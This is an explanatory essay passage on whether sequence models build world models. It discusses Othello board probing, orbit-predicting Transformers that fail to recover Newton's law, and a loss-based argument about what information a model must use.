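Othello is a board game in which the list of moves determines the position of every piece. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a Transformer on lists of legal moves and found that a small classifier could recover the board position from its internal activations. When they changed the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed too, which is evidence that it used its representation of the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear classifier can recover the position if it labels pieces as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

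Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks also rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that organizes games by their boards should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. On a second measure, how well the network tells different boards apart, the first scored 0.62 and the other 0.84. Four other architectures improved on the first measure after training on Othello but got worse on the second.

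The networks tended to treat boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can contain information that it doesn't rely on when learning a new task from a few examples. The networks also hadn't reached the lowest possible loss, since their top choice was a legal move only about 90% of the time. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so a perfect predictor would have to distinguish them.

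### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

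Part of this test goes beyond what predicting orbits requires, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit if the planet is much lighter than its sun. But this doesn't explain why the formulas also had the wrong dependence on distance. Good predictions also don't guarantee minimal log loss, since an R² of 0.9999 allows typical errors of 1% of the spread in positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, which is too inaccurate for calculating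 distances.

They then trained networks on simpler data, with exact coordinates and a single fixed sun. To stop errors from building up, they added noise to the earlier positions during training. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Earlier positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
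| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

With two positions, a network can predict the next one from the approximate rule

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration is the only part that isn't a simple sum of the inputs, and it is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead calculate the ellipse and follow it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. This method was also less affected by noise.

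The network that represented the force more accurately was the worse predictor. Liu and colleagues produced it by restricting the network's input, and they chose the restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would have favoured Kepler's method. Similarly, the one-layer network trained on congruential generators copied repeating low bits instead of running the recurrence.

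### A weaker claim about representation

Low loss rules out some simple ways of predicting. For the machine that cycles through 0, 1 and a coin flip, the lowest possible loss is 1/3 of a bit per symbol once the predictor knows its place in the cycle. A predictor that uses only the last symbol can't get below 0.92 bits. A network with a loss of 0.4 bits must therefore use earlier symbols too, whatever its architecture.

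The same reasoning applies under any limit on size and running time. Suppose a model's loss is within δ bits per token of the lowest that any predictor within the limit can reach. Then no change that keeps the model within the limit can lower its loss by more than δ bits per token. So if a model within the limit could use some fact about the earlier text, and ignoring that fact would leave more than δ bits per token to gain, this model must already be using the fact or something equally informative.

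This claim depends on the limit, so it doesn't apply to a secure generator's fresh seed. It also doesn't cover facts that matter too rarely to change the average loss by δ, or text unlike the training data. It covers the information that affects the model's predictions, but not how the model stores that information or what method it uses. The model may use a method that the generating process never uses, such as inferring a missing row of a table.

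Nobody can measure δ for natural text, because the lowest feasible loss is unknown. But a model's loss can still show that the model isn't relying only on a specific simple method. For example, counts of word pairs show how well a predictor could do using only the previous word, so any model with a lower loss must use more than that word.

Sutskever's example of people's thoughts and feelings fits this weaker claim if the text contains evidence of them that a model can use and they affect later text often enough. To predict a character's next words, a model may need to estimate how angry the character is, but it doesn't need to reproduce the process in the writer's mind that made the character angry.
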